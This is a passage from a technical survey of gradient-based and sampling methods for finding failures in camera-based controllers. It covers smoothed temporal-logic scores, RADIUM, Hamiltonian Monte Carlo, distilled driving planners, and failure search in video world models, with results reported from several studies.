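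where $w_t$ is the weight that the gradient gives to frame $t$. For rollout B from the earlier example, in which the aircraft drifts to within 0.9 m of the edge, the weights are:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (m) | 8.0 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Exact minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Smoothed, $\beta = 1$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
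| Smoothed, $\beta = 5$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Sparsemax, $\gamma = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A larger $\beta$ approximates the exact minimum more closely but brings back the exact minimum's problems. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) therefore suggests changing $\beta$ during the search, and *STLCG++* (2025) describes the common practice of making the approximation more accurate towards the end.

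Long rollouts dilute the weight on dangerous frames. With $\beta = 1$, a dangerous frame with a margin of 5 m gets 94% of the weight among ten harmless frames with margins of 10 m, but only 43% among 200. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu et al., 2026) measured this effect on a simulated robot arm working beside a person. As the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the weight on the moments that broke the safety rule fell from 0.22 to 0.04.

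Their remedy, in the table's last row, gives frame $t$ the weight $\max(0, \theta - m_t)/\gamma$ and chooses $\theta$ so that the weights add up to 1. Frames with margins above $\theta$ get no weight, however many there are. On the robot arm, the weight on the violating moments stayed at 1 for every length.

Both smoothed minima lie below the exact one. Damera and colleagues want this because they design safe movements and prefer to err on the side of caution. In a failure search, however, the smoothed score can drop below zero when nothing has gone wrong, so a safe rollout can be counted as a failure. For rollout B with $\beta = 1$, the smoothed score is 0.3 m instead of 0.9 m, and with 238 frames the gap can reach 5.5 m. The search should follow the smoothed score but use the exact one to decide whether a rollout has failed.

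### Flat stretches and jumps

The taxiing generator and controller form a single network with ReLU units, as Cai and colleagues describe. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network is therefore made up of flat pieces joined at kinks, and it has a derivative everywhere except at the kinks. Each derivative holds only within its own piece, so a step that crosses into another piece can raise the score. Halving the step until the score falls is a simple safeguard.

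Some controllers give the same output when the image changes slightly. If software clips the braking command at 1 and the network outputs 1.3, a slightly altered image still produces full braking, so the gradient of the command with respect to that frame is zero.

Thresholds are worse. If a controller brakes fully when the estimated distance is below 30 m and otherwise not at all, the derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold. The gradient with respect to the latent code is then zero too, even though a change in the code that moves the estimate from 29.9 to 30.1 m releases the brake.

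Averaging over random changes to the codes reveals such jumps:

$$g = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^N \big[J(z+\sigma\xi_i) - J(z)\big]\,\xi_i, \qquad \xi_i\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

This estimate needs only rollouts, and some of the changed codes will land on the other side of the threshold, but the estimate is often very noisy. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) shows that averaging exact derivatives gives a biased answer when the system has jumps, while the rollout-based estimate stays unbiased. Replacing the jump with a steep slope does not fully solve the problem, because a limited sample may miss the slope entirely. The paper proposes a weighted mix of the two estimates.

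In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) asked whether this bias is the main obstacle. Switching between the estimates near jumps made learning more reliable in controlled tests. On robot control tasks, a method that limited the noise without looking for jumps also gave strong results.

Physical contact also causes jumps. *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (2024) found that the errors of exact derivatives grow after contact and keep growing over long trajectories. This hardly affects the taxiing and braking systems, because their rollouts can end at the first collision, but it would matter for a robot hand or a walking robot.

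A simulator can also disrupt gradients in avoidable ways. The driving simulator that Nachkov and colleagues used represents collisions as yes or no, which gives no useful derivative, so a search should use the distance instead. They added a tiny number under a square root, because its derivative is infinite at zero, and replaced an angle-wrapping formula that jumped at the end of each full turn.

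When one car moves in front of another, occlusion makes a pixel jump from one car's colour to the other's, and an ordinary derivative of the pixel's colour misses the jump. A neural generator draws the edge as a steep but continuous transition, so the derivative exists but can be very large.

### Time and memory

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer at every frame, so memory use grows with the length of the rollout. If memory runs out, a program can store only the states and codes and recompute each image when the backward pass reaches it. For the taxiing aircraft, the program would store four numbers per frame and generate every image twice.

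Dawson and colleagues timed rollouts with and without derivatives in their own simulator:

| Task | Rollout alone (s) | With derivatives (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking on a highway | 0.70 | 1.72 |
| Crossing an intersection | 2.22 | 6.65 |
| Drone among fixed obstacles | 0.39 | 1.77 |
| Grasping an object | 0.0045 | 0.0049 |

A gradient took at most about five times as much compute as a plain rollout. Estimating the same gradient for a braking rollout by changing one number at a time would take 952 extra rollouts. Diffusion models run their network many times for each image, which multiplies the time and memory needed, so only approximate gradients may be feasible.

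### Local minima and false failures

Gradient descent stops at the first local minimum it reaches, so it may miss failures like the one in the earlier taxiing experiment that began with a turn away from the edge. The simplest remedy is to restart from many codes drawn from the prior. If one start in 20 leads to a failure, 50 starts have a 92% chance of finding at least one. Restarts can run in parallel and tend to find different failures.

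Adding moderate noise to the steps also helps. In the planning experiments of Psenka and colleagues, a medium amount of noise on the states raised the success rate from 54.8% to 59.0%, but twice that amount lowered it to 50.6%. As tasks got longer, the success rate of plain gradient descent also fell less than that of the cross-entropy method. Gradient descent succeeded less often at 40 steps (51.0% against 61.4%) but more often at 50 steps (37.6% against 30.2%).

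Gradients can also mislead a search when part of the loop is a learned model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) found that gradient-based planning led to plans that relied on the model's errors, reaching the goal in the model but failing in the simulator. The cross-entropy method showed almost no such gap. A likely reason, according to the paper, is that training rewards the model for accurate predictions but does nothing to make its derivatives smooth.

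A generator trained on images has the same weakness. A gradient search may find a code at which the generator draws a smeared centreline that no camera would record, and then move further in that direction. Keeping codes within the prior's range limits this but does not rule it out. Failures found with gradients therefore need checking against the original simulator even more than those found by random sampling.

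### Langevin sampling and RADIUM

Dawson and colleagues combine gradients, noise and the prior in one method, RADIUM. Instead of minimising the failure score, it draws samples from a distribution that favours conditions which are both likely and dangerous. In terms of the failure score $J$, the distribution is approximately

$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{-\tau\max(J(x),\,0)},$$

where $x$ contains everything the search may vary and $p_0$ is the prior. The method raises $\tau$ from 0 towards 1, so it starts with ordinary conditions and gradually concentrates on failures. This makes it less likely that all the samples end up at the same one.

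Each move is a Langevin step, which follows the gradient of $\log p$ and adds noise:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\nabla\log p(x) + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\xi, \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The method then accepts the new point with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)\,q(x'\mid x)}\right), \qquad q(x'\mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x'-x-\epsilon\nabla\log p(x)\|^2}{4\epsilon}\right),$$

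and otherwise stays where it is. The ratio compares how probable the two points are, and also how easily the method could step back.

A one-dimensional example shows how this test handles bad gradients. The prior is a standard Gaussian, $\tau = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$, and the current code is 0.5, with a failure score of 2 m. If the score falls by 3 m per unit of code, $\nabla\log p$ is −0.5 + 3 = 2.5, and the step without noise moves the code to 0.625. The new score is 1.625 m, the acceptance ratio is about 1.01, and the method accepts the step.

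If an occlusion made the computed slope −100 instead of −3, the step would lead to 5.5, far outside the codes that are likely under the prior. Even if that code caused a failure, the chance of accepting it would be less than one in $10^{50}$. Plain gradient descent, which accepts every step, would have moved there.

#### What the experiments found

RADIUM looks for failures and repairs the controller in alternation, so that each round attacks the latest version. Dawson and colleagues tested it on systems with and without cameras. The four types of camera task had between 4 and 30 failure parameters:

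| Task | Failure parameters | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 4 | Positions of the object and of a distracting one |
| Drone | 12 | Wind speed and obstacle positions |
| Highway | 20 | Actions of the other cars |
| Intersection | 30 | Actions of the crossing cars |

These are scene parameters, not latent codes. The researchers wrote their own renderer, which traces rays through simple geometric shapes, and passed the gradient through it. The chain is the same as the one derived above, with the renderer in place of the generator.

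Dawson and colleagues compared RADIUM with a plain gradient attack and a black-box search based on reinforcement learning. They counted how often the repaired controllers failed in 1,000 random tests. On tasks without cameras, the methods that used gradients did better than those that did not. The plain gradient attack lost this advantage on tasks with cameras, possibly because occlusions made its gradients unreliable. RADIUM still achieved low failure rates on these tasks, which they credit to its accept/reject test, because it could refuse large steps caused by bad gradients.

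RADIUM without gradients also did well on the camera tasks, and the gradient version beat it only on some of them. Much of the benefit may therefore come from sampling varied failures rather than from the gradients. The failure rate after repair is only an indirect measure of how many failures a search finds.

The researchers then tested the highway controller on a one-tenth-scale model car. Its failure rate fell from 25% to 5% after repair, but with 20 trials per controller, that is five failures against one, which could be chance. The simulated tests are stronger evidence, because the failure rate fell from 4.4% to 0.6% over 1,000 trials. A crash that RADIUM had predicted in simulation also happened on the model car.

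A theorem in the paper bounds the number of sampling steps by roughly the square of the number of variables. It assumes that the score's slope changes gradually, and that far from the centre the prior curves more strongly than the score does. The taxiing system does not meet the first assumption, because its ReLU units and the minimum over time make the slope change abruptly at some points. Smoothing both would help, but the theorem would then apply to the smoothed system, not the original one.

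### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Langevin steps are short, so a sampler may need many of them to cross from one failure to another. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes longer moves by treating the code sequence as a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is $-\log p$. Each move starts with a random push $r$ and then repeats

$$r \leftarrow r + \tfrac{h}{2}\nabla\log p(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + h\,r, \qquad r \leftarrow r + \tfrac{h}{2}\nabla\log p(x),$$

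where $h$ is the step size. The gradient bends the ball's path towards likely failures. At the end, an accept/reject test corrects for the errors of taking finite steps.

Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, used this method to sample sequences of disturbances that make a controller fail. A strict distribution over failures gives every safe sequence a probability of zero, which leaves the sampler with no slope to follow. They therefore replaced the strict condition with a penalty:

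$$\log p(x) = \log p_0(x) - \frac{\max(J(x),0)^2}{2\epsilon} + \text{const}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the variance of the smoothing, and values between 0.01 and 0.1 worked well. At 0.1, a sequence that misses failure by one unit is about 150 times less probable. The right value depends on the units, and a margin of several metres would need a much larger one. Once a sequence fails, the penalty disappears and only the prior matters, so the sampler drifts towards more likely failures.

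They compared it with random sampling and with particle Gibbs, a black-box sampler:

| System | Share failing: Hamiltonian | Particle Gibbs | Random | Time: Hamiltonian (min) | Time: random (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 98% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 22 | 2 |
| Car at a crosswalk | 78% | 17% | 0.05% | 40 | 3 |
| Lunar lander | 16% | 0.024% | 0.003% | 375 | 13 |

The paper reports a speed advantage of 5 to 10 times, but its failure shares and total times imply about 30 times as many failures per minute as random sampling for the pendulum and over 100 times as many for the car. Successive samples resemble each other, so not all of these failures are distinct. The Hamiltonian method also scored best on all three systems on the paper's coverage measure, which is less sensitive to repeats. At the crosswalk, it found pedestrian movements that the other methods never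 sampled.

A single run may still stay near one kind of failure, so Delecki and colleagues started 10 to 30 runs from different points. For the lander, which had several isolated kinds of failure, they chose the starting points with a black-box optimiser. A latent-code search could do the same, for example by running CMA-ES briefly to find promising sequences and then using gradients to sample around them. None of the three systems has a camera, so the experiments did not test the method with gradients through images.

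### Stand-ins for parts without derivatives

The lander's original controller was a table of actions, which has no useful derivatives. Delecki and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the table and took gradients through the network instead. A network can replace any component this way, but it may fail where the original is safe, or vice versa. It is best used to find candidate failures, which then have to be tested on the original system.

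Katz and colleagues built the taxiing generator by training a simple network to copy the images of a larger convolutional generator. When they trained the simple network as a GAN instead, it seemed to produce only images of the gaps between dashes. A gradient search through that version could not have tested how the controller reacts to the dashes.

For a photorealistic simulator, one can replace only the backward pass. *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull et al., 2025) renders each image in Unreal Engine, a game engine that provides no derivatives, then computes the gradient in a matching scene in Mitsuba, a renderer that does. Its attacks paint patterns on objects to fool image-recognition networks, and in one test a classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 9.5%. The networks do not steer anything, so this result is also open-loop.

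#### Distilled driving planners

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) use a video model that is too slow for any search. It takes about 1.4 hours on a GPU to render one 5.4-second scene from six cameras. They estimate that even a gradient-free search with the real planner in the loop would take about 4,300 GPU-hours to produce 50 scenes.

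Seyam and colleagues removed the images from the search. A driving planner of this kind has a perception part, which turns images into internal features, and a planning head, which turns the features into a path. They copied the planning head unchanged and put a small adapter network in front of it. They trained the adapter to reproduce, from the true positions of cars and lanes, the features that the perception part would have computed. The adapter has 0.83 million parameters, compared with about 90 million for the full planner.

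Gradient descent then adjusted another car's acceleration and steering until it got in the planner's way. A MAP-Elites archive kept attacks with different timings and approach angles. The researchers discarded the 15% of attacks that the planner could not have escaped safely. The same check would remove the unavoidable collisions from the braking benchmark. The search took about 30 GPU-hours per planner, plus 70 to render the 50 scenes the researchers kept.

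On ordinary driving data, the stand-ins predicted 54% to 57% of the real planners' collisions, and 60% to 67% of the collisions they predicted were real. When the attacks found with the stand-ins were rendered and tested on the original planners, one planner hit the attacking car in 32 of 50 scenes and the other in 26 of 50.

In a separate closed-loop test, training on these scenes cut the first planner's collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% and the second's from 37.5% to 19.2%. The gradients also made the scenes partly specific to each planner. When the second planner trained on scenes made for the first, its collision rate fell by only 6.7 percentage points instead of 18.3.

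The shortcut works because perception rarely caused the collisions. In about 96% of those that Seyam and colleagues analysed, the planner had detected the other car and still hit it. A search for visual failures cannot use the shortcut, because glare or a worn centreline will never mislead an adapter that receives true positions. Such a search needs gradients that pass through the images. The taxiing and braking generators are small enough to provide them, and so is the one that Akinwande and colleagues built with the sun's altitude as its latent variable, although they sampled at random in their own search for failures.

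## What changes when the generator is a video world model?

A video world model predicts future camera frames from past frames and the actions taken. It replaces both the taxiing generator and the equations of motion, because the predicted frames show where the vehicle goes and what everything around it does. A search can therefore vary how other cars behave as well as how the scene looks. But a world model usually has no variable for the distance to an obstacle, so the search has to compute the failure score from the video.

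### One block of noise for a whole clip

Many of these models are diffusion models, which turn a block of Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ into a clip in, say, 50 steps. At each step, a network estimates the noise $\hat n$ still present in the current block $x^\tau$, and the program computes

$$\hat x = \frac{x^\tau - \sigma^\tau\hat n}{\alpha^\tau}, \qquad x^{\tau-1} = \alpha^{\tau-1}\hat x + \sigma^{\tau-1}\hat n.$$

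Here $\hat x$ is the current guess at the finished clip, and $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ set the proportions of clip and noise at each stage. These steps add no new randomness, so the finished clip is a fixed function of its inputs,

$$o = F(\varepsilon, h, a),$$

where the initial noise $\varepsilon$ serves as the latent code, $h$ contains the past frames and $a$ the actions.

The model corrects all frames of a clip together and is trained on real video, so it supplies most of the temporal coherence. Within a clip, the search therefore needs no interpolation or limit on the change per frame. If the model was trained on independent noise, the autoregressive rule could even do harm, because it would produce noise unlike the noise used in training.

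With a video world model, the search has to handle a very large number of variables. A GAN can expand two numbers into a picture, but each diffusion step returns a block of the same shape as its input, so the noise must be as large as the clip. The models in the table reduce the number of variables somewhat by compressing each patch of 8 × 8 pixels into four numbers and running the diffusion on those.

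| | Small test car | Vista (driving) | Ctrl-World (robot arm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 128 × 128 | 576 × 1,024 | 192 × 320 |
| Noise values per image | 1,024 | 36,864 | 3,840 |
| Images per clip | 1 | 25 | 15 (5 from each of 3 cameras) |
| Noise values per clip | 1,024 | 921,600 | 57,600 |
| Time covered | 0.05 s | 2.5 s | 1 s |
| Denoising steps | 5 | 50 | 50 |

Full-covariance CMA-ES would need terabytes of memory to search Vista's noise, and random sampling can cover only a few clips when each takes a minute or more to generate. Gradient-based search is the obvious alternative.

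### Gradient descent on the noise

Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, used gradients to search the noise of all three models in the table. For Vista and Ctrl-World, a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images or video, supplies the score. The user describes an event such as a collision or a spill, and the network answers whether the clip shows it, with a single "yes" or "no". With the sign turned round to match the failure score used so far, the score is

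$$J = \log P(\text{no}) - \log P(\text{yes}).$$

$J$ is 3.9 when the network gives "yes" a probability of 2%, zero at 50%, and −4.6 at 99%, so a collision counts as a failure once the network assigns it a probability above 50%. Unlike a margin in metres, this score depends on how accurately the network interprets the video. Seo and colleagues found the standard version of their network unreliable on driving scenes, so they used one fine-tuned on driving video, together with a second network that compares clips with text descriptions. For the robot arm, the network classified failures much less accurately from one camera than from all three.

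The score can also improve without any meaningful change in the video, so the researchers judged the finished driving clips with evaluators that were not used in the search.

#### Skipping the denoising steps

The exact gradient of $J$ with respect to the noise is a product of Jacobians, like the exact closed-loop gradient, but with one factor per denoising step. Computing it for Vista was impractical even on an 80 GB GPU.

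The method avoids the product with a rough approximation. Earlier work on image diffusion had found that changing one number in a half-finished block mainly changes the same number in the network's output, by a similar factor everywhere. If that holds exactly, every Jacobian is a multiple of the identity matrix, and so is their product:

$$\nabla_\varepsilon J \approx \beta\,\nabla_o J.$$

The program computes how each number in the finished clip should change before it is decoded, then changes the corresponding number in the noise in the same direction. The constant $\beta$ affects only the step size.

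On Ctrl-World, where the exact gradient fits in memory, the shortcut improved the score but the exact gradient did not. Seo and colleagues suspect that the exact gradient vanished or lost accuracy to rounding errors over 50 steps. The comparison therefore supports using the shortcut as a practical search direction, but doesn't show that it is close to the true gradient.

The search is also very local. The program limits the length of each gradient to 1 and uses a step size of 1, so 20 steps move the Vista noise by at most about 20, while two independently drawn noise blocks are about $\sqrt{2\times 921{,}600} \approx 1{,}358$ apart. Because the method adjusts one randomly drawn future and stays far from most others, the researchers suggest drawing several samples first and refining the best.

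### Why the most probable noise is the wrong noise

A search that optimizes only the score soon reaches noise unlike the noise the model trained on. Penalizing improbable noise fails to prevent this because the noise has so many dimensions.

The Gaussian density is highest at the zero vector, where for Vista it is about $10^{200{,}000}$ times the density at an ordinary noise sample. Yet a random draw practically never lands near zero, because that region has so little volume. The volume at distance $r$ from the origin grows as $r^{D-1}$, where $D$ is the number of variables, while the density falls as $e^{-r^2/2}$. Their product peaks close to $r = \sqrt D$, the usual norm of a Gaussian code, which is 960 for Vista. Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but the sequences that occur in practice have about 600 heads.

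Nearly all samples fall in a region called the typical set. A method that maximises prior density, as adaptive stress testing does through its likelihood reward, would pull the noise towards zero and away from this set. Samplers such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are less affected because their random pushes tend to keep them in the set.

Seo and colleagues therefore penalise three departures from typical noise:

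$$\lambda_1\big(\|\varepsilon\|-\sqrt D\big)^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{k}\big\|\hat\Sigma - I\big\|_F^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda_3}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\hat p_b-\bar p)^2.$$

**Norm.** The first term keeps the noise at the right distance from the origin. But a block with no randomness can also satisfy this term. For example, if every number in the block equals 1, its norm is exactly $\sqrt D$.

**Isotropy.** The second term penalizes that block. The program repeatedly shuffles the numbers, cuts them into $m$ groups of $k$, and computes the groups' average second-moment matrix $\hat\Sigma$, which should be close to the identity matrix. With the Vista setting of $k = 192$, the penalty before weighting is about 0.04 for ordinary noise and 191 for the block of ones.

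**Flat spectrum.** Shuffling destroys information about position, so sorting the numbers of a genuine noise sample to rise smoothly from one corner of the image to the other would not change the first two terms. The third term measures the power $\hat p_b$ in each of $B$ spatial-frequency bands and penalises differences from the average $\bar p$. The sorted sample has nearly all its power in the lowest band, so its penalty is large.

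None of the three terms compares the noise in one frame with the noise in the next. Noise that repeated the same pattern in all 25 frames would satisfy all three, although identical noise is known to freeze the output of some video models. Twenty short steps are probably too few to produce such noise, but a longer search would need a fourth term that compares frames.

### A car with known dynamics

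To check whether the method finds only failures that can really happen, Seo and colleagues built a small simulated car. It drives at 1 m/s, receives a turning command every 0.05 s, and turns the opposite way with 20% probability. It fails if it enters a circle of radius 0.25 m. They trained a world model on 4,000 recorded runs and tested it on 5,000 pairs of a starting state and a command sequence. For each pair, they ran the original simulation 10,000 times and labelled the pair "can fail" if any run entered the circle.

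Here a small network that estimates the safety margin from the image replaces the vision-language model, and the search follows the exact gradient through the five denoising steps. With ten search steps per frame, the method found most of the possible failures and raised few false alarms. Choosing the best of ten random samples missed many failures. Without the penalties, the search produced many failures that the true car could not have. Classifier guidance, a common alternative that adjusts the clip during every denoising step, also produced many such failures.

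The labels are imperfect. A failure that requires six wrong turns in a row at one particular moment would occur about once in 15,625 runs, so 10,000 simulations would often miss it. Some of the false alarms may therefore be real failures.

The researchers also measured how far the generated images strayed from the training data. Ordinary samples scored 167 and steered ones 172. Steering without any penalties raised the score to 697, while removing just the norm term raised it to 206 and removing just the isotropy term raised it to 187. Removing the spectrum term made almost no difference, though that term may matter more for larger images.

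### Driving scenes and robot arms

The tests of Vista used 100 scenes from just before an event, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a car merging, and 200 dashcam clips that end in a collision. Vista received the images from just before the event and the path the car actually took. After 20 search steps, its clips matched the described events better than the best of an equal number of random clips. Video quality fell slightly towards the end of the search, and fell further without the penalties. On five rare events, 20 search steps also beat the best of 40 random clips, but five is a small sample.

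The Ctrl-World tests used 100 recorded failures from six tasks, such as pouring coffee beans or stacking blocks. The model was given the first images and the recorded movements from each failure and was supposed to generate a failure too. Recall, the share of failures it reproduced, rose from 54% without steering to 94% with ten search steps. Random sampling with the same number of clips again did worse than the search.

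"Equal budget" here means the same number of generated clips. Each search step also needs a backward pass through the vision-language model, so it takes a little more compute than a random sample. One Vista clip takes 1 to 2 minutes on a modern graphics card, and a 20-step search takes about half an hour.

High recall alone is weak evidence, since a method that turned every clip into a failure would score 100%. The steered model predicted failures for some movements that had succeeded in reality. Seo and colleagues argue that many of these were risky movements that happened to go well. They then retrained a robot controller with less weight on the demonstrations that failed under steering, and its success rate rose from 39% to 71%. This suggests that many of the predicted failures were informative.

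They also tried to steer a version of Vista that had never trained on collisions. Its steered clips matched the word "collision" less well than random clips from the version trained on collisions. In one example, the other car disappeared. Reassuringly, the method does not force an event the model cannot represent. But this also means that a failure search may find no collisions only because the training videos contained none.

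### The controller does not react

In all these tests, the actions $a$ stay fixed while the search changes the noise. Vista receives four points along the car's future path and generates 2.5 seconds of video in which the car follows them. In one steered clip, the car ahead stays where it is and the test car keeps driving towards it. A controller that saw those images might well have braked. At full braking, the earlier braking system stops a car travelling at 20 m/s in about 2.5 seconds, the length of the clip.

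This kind of search therefore tests whether a plan could turn out badly, not whether a camera-based controller would fail. It can report accidents that the controller would have avoided, and it misses every failure in which an image causes the controller to act wrongly, because no controller receives the images. Seo and colleagues state that they evaluate candidate movements and not a complete controller in a closed loop.

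### Closing the loop chunk by chunk

The loop can close at the joins between clips. For chunk $c$,

$$a_c = \pi(h_c), \qquad o_c = F(\varepsilon_c, h_c, a_c),$$

and the last frames of $o_c$ go into $h_{c+1}$. The controller sees generated images and chooses its next actions from them. Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *PiL-World*, test robot controllers this way, with 15 generated frames per chunk. Their controllers already plan a batch of movements at a time, so the chunks suit them.

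The car's braking system chooses a new command 20 times a second, but with whole Vista clips it could react only every 2.5 seconds. A program could instead keep only the first frame of each clip and generate a new clip after every action. At Vista's 10 frames a second, an 11.9-second approach would then take 119 clips, or 2 to 4 hours for a single rollout. Faster models make this less impractical, and *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) reports generating 25 frames in 2.3 seconds.

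#### Coherence at the joins

The model keeps frames consistent within a chunk, but each new chunk starts from fresh noise, and only the remembered frames connect it to the previous one. If the model receives only the last frame, it has no record of how fast anything was moving, and a pedestrian hidden behind a van in that frame may never reappear. Ma and colleagues therefore give the model several recent frames, not just the last. *GE-Sim 2.0* adds a few frames from much earlier. It also predicts the robot's joint positions, because the commanded positions gradually drift from the real ones.

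Memory does not stop errors from building up, because the frames in memory are soon generated ones too. In tests by Ma and colleagues, people marked the first obvious hallucination in each rollout. On average it came 70% of the way through, compared with 42% for Ctrl-World, but on a block-stacking task it came after only 43%. *WorldCycle* (2026) proposes a check that needs no real recording. The check commands a movement and then its exact reverse, and compares the matching frames on the way out and back.

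#### The gradient across chunks

Suppose the failure happens in the second clip. The first clip's noise affects it through the remembered frames $h_1$:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \varepsilon_0} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial o_1}\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial h} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial h}\right)\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial \varepsilon_0}.$$

The shortcut handles only the last factor, which connects a clip to its own noise. The bracket, which describes how the second clip responds to different past frames and actions, still requires derivatives through all the denoising steps, and those derivatives seem to have failed on Ctrl-World. Long chains of chunks add to the problem. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) found that repeated calls to a learned model led to unstable gradients, so it predicts a longer stretch in one call. In a failure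 search, longer chunks also mean that the controller reacts less often.

When Seo and colleagues generate longer videos, they optimise the noise for one segment after another. This avoids the bracket, but the search then looks only for the worst outcome within each segment's few seconds. The taxiing failure that began with a turn away from the edge would be hard to find this way. Tree search over clips might do better. A rollout of five Vista clips has only five choices in sequence, and a program can return to an earlier clip boundary by reloading the stored frames. Nobody seems to have tried this with a camera-based controller.

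### Do generated failures match real ones?

A closed loop can make a world model's predictions far too pessimistic. When Ma and colleagues ran a robot controller inside Ctrl-World, it succeeded in 11.5% of attempts at sorting cubes, compared with 83.3% on the real robot. Their own model predicted 68.3%. Averaged over three tasks, the gap between predicted and real success rates was 63.2 percentage points for Ctrl-World and 12.0 for their model. In the fixed-action tests, however, unsteered Ctrl-World's predictions were too optimistic. The two studies used different tasks and training data, but a likely reason for the difference is that in a closed loop, a flawed image can cause the controller to take a wrong action, which produces more unfamiliar images. A failure search in such a loop would find failures almost at once but reveal little about the controller.

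The most detailed comparison comes from Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*. They ran robot-arm controllers in a closed loop inside seven world models and compared the failures with runs from the same starting conditions in conventional simulators and on a real humanoid robot. In one part of the benchmark, they looked for failure boundaries, pairs of similar scenes between which the controller's success rate changes by at least 30 points. They also repeated the runs in both simulators, RoboTwin and LIBERO, to see how much the results vary by chance. These are the figures for RoboTwin:

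| Comparison on RoboTwin | World models | Simulator rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Correlation across controllers: success rate | −0.31 to 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Correlation across controllers: stage at which they fail | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Boundary pairs where the success rate changes in the right direction | 26% to 76% | 95% to 100% |

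The world model that best predicted success rates (correlation 0.60) barely predicted the stage at which controllers failed (0.05). In a task that involves arranging blocks by size, one controller failed while grasping the small block in 66% of simulator runs. In one world model, it failed this way in only 6% of runs and failed mostly while placing blocks.

The boundary results matter most for a search, which depends on the model correctly predicting the effects of small changes. The models underestimated the change in success rate in 95.2% of comparisons. Turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut one controller's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Only two of the seven models predicted any drop, and both predicted 20 percentage points.

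*Inertial Video World Models* (2026) shows a similar flattening in a task of opening and closing a drawer. Four versions of a controller, from barely trained to fully trained, had real success rates from 0% to 87.1%. In the best of five world models, their success rates ranged from 13.9% to 69.4%. All these tests used robot arms and randomly sampled noise. Driving models may do better or worse, but a search for bad outcomes will probably hit a model's errors more often than random sampling does.

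Generated failures can still be realistic enough to help train a failure detector. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) took the robot's movements from recorded failures and used a world model to generate videos of the same movements in other scenes, without searching the noise. A detector trained on 66 real recordings found 28 of 36 failures in a separate set of real recordings. Adding 75 generated clips to its training data raised that to 33 and reduced false alarms on 41 successful runs from 5 to none.

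A world model's uncertainty might help filter out bad clips. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, used such a measure to monitor a real two-armed robot that plugs in cables. They trained a small world model only on successful runs and raised an alarm when its uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Averaged over 32 calibrations of the threshold, this caught 95.1% of failures and correctly passed 87.9% of successful runs, but the test had only nine failures and seven successes.

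The experiment did not compare generated failures with real ones, but it reveals a problem with filtering by uncertainty. A model trained only on successes is as uncertain about real failures as about hallucinations, so the filter would discard both. Training on recorded failures, as Seo and colleagues did with collisions and Ma and colleagues did with failed robot movements, should make the model less uncertain about real failures. The filter might then be able to distinguish them from hallucinations, at least for the kinds of failure in the recordings.

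## Which method finds more failures for the same budget?

Any search method has to beat random sampling, which draws code sequences from the prior and runs a rollout with each. Random sampling needs only the score, spends no time choosing codes and can run on many computers at once.

### How many random rollouts it takes

Suppose that a random rollout fails with probability $p$. The chance that $N$ independent rollouts contain no failure is $(1-p)^N$, which is close to $e^{-pN}$ when $p$ is small. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires this number to fall to 0.05:

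$$e^{-pN} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If one rollout in 10,000 fails, about 30,000 rollouts are needed. The first failure comes after 10,000 on average, but the first 10,000 have a 37% chance of containing none. Conversely, after $N$ rollouts without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about $3/N$.

The rule for the code sequence can matter more than the search method. In the earlier table for the simplified taxiing loop, about 1 random rollout in 74 failed when the errors persisted with $\rho = 0.9$, so about 220 rollouts would be enough to find a failure. With independent errors, the failure rate was about 1 in a trillion, so random sampling would need 3 trillion rollouts, which would take 95 years at a thousand per second.

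### Random sampling on the braking benchmark

The best direct evidence comes from the greyscale braking system. Akinwande and colleagues ran 5,000 rollouts in each of its 10,000 cells of starting states, drawing the starting states and codes at random. By the formula above, this gives a 95% chance of finding a failure in any cell where more than 0.06% of random rollouts fail. They then ran several rounds of targeted sampling, but the initial uniform sampling found most of the failing trajectories.

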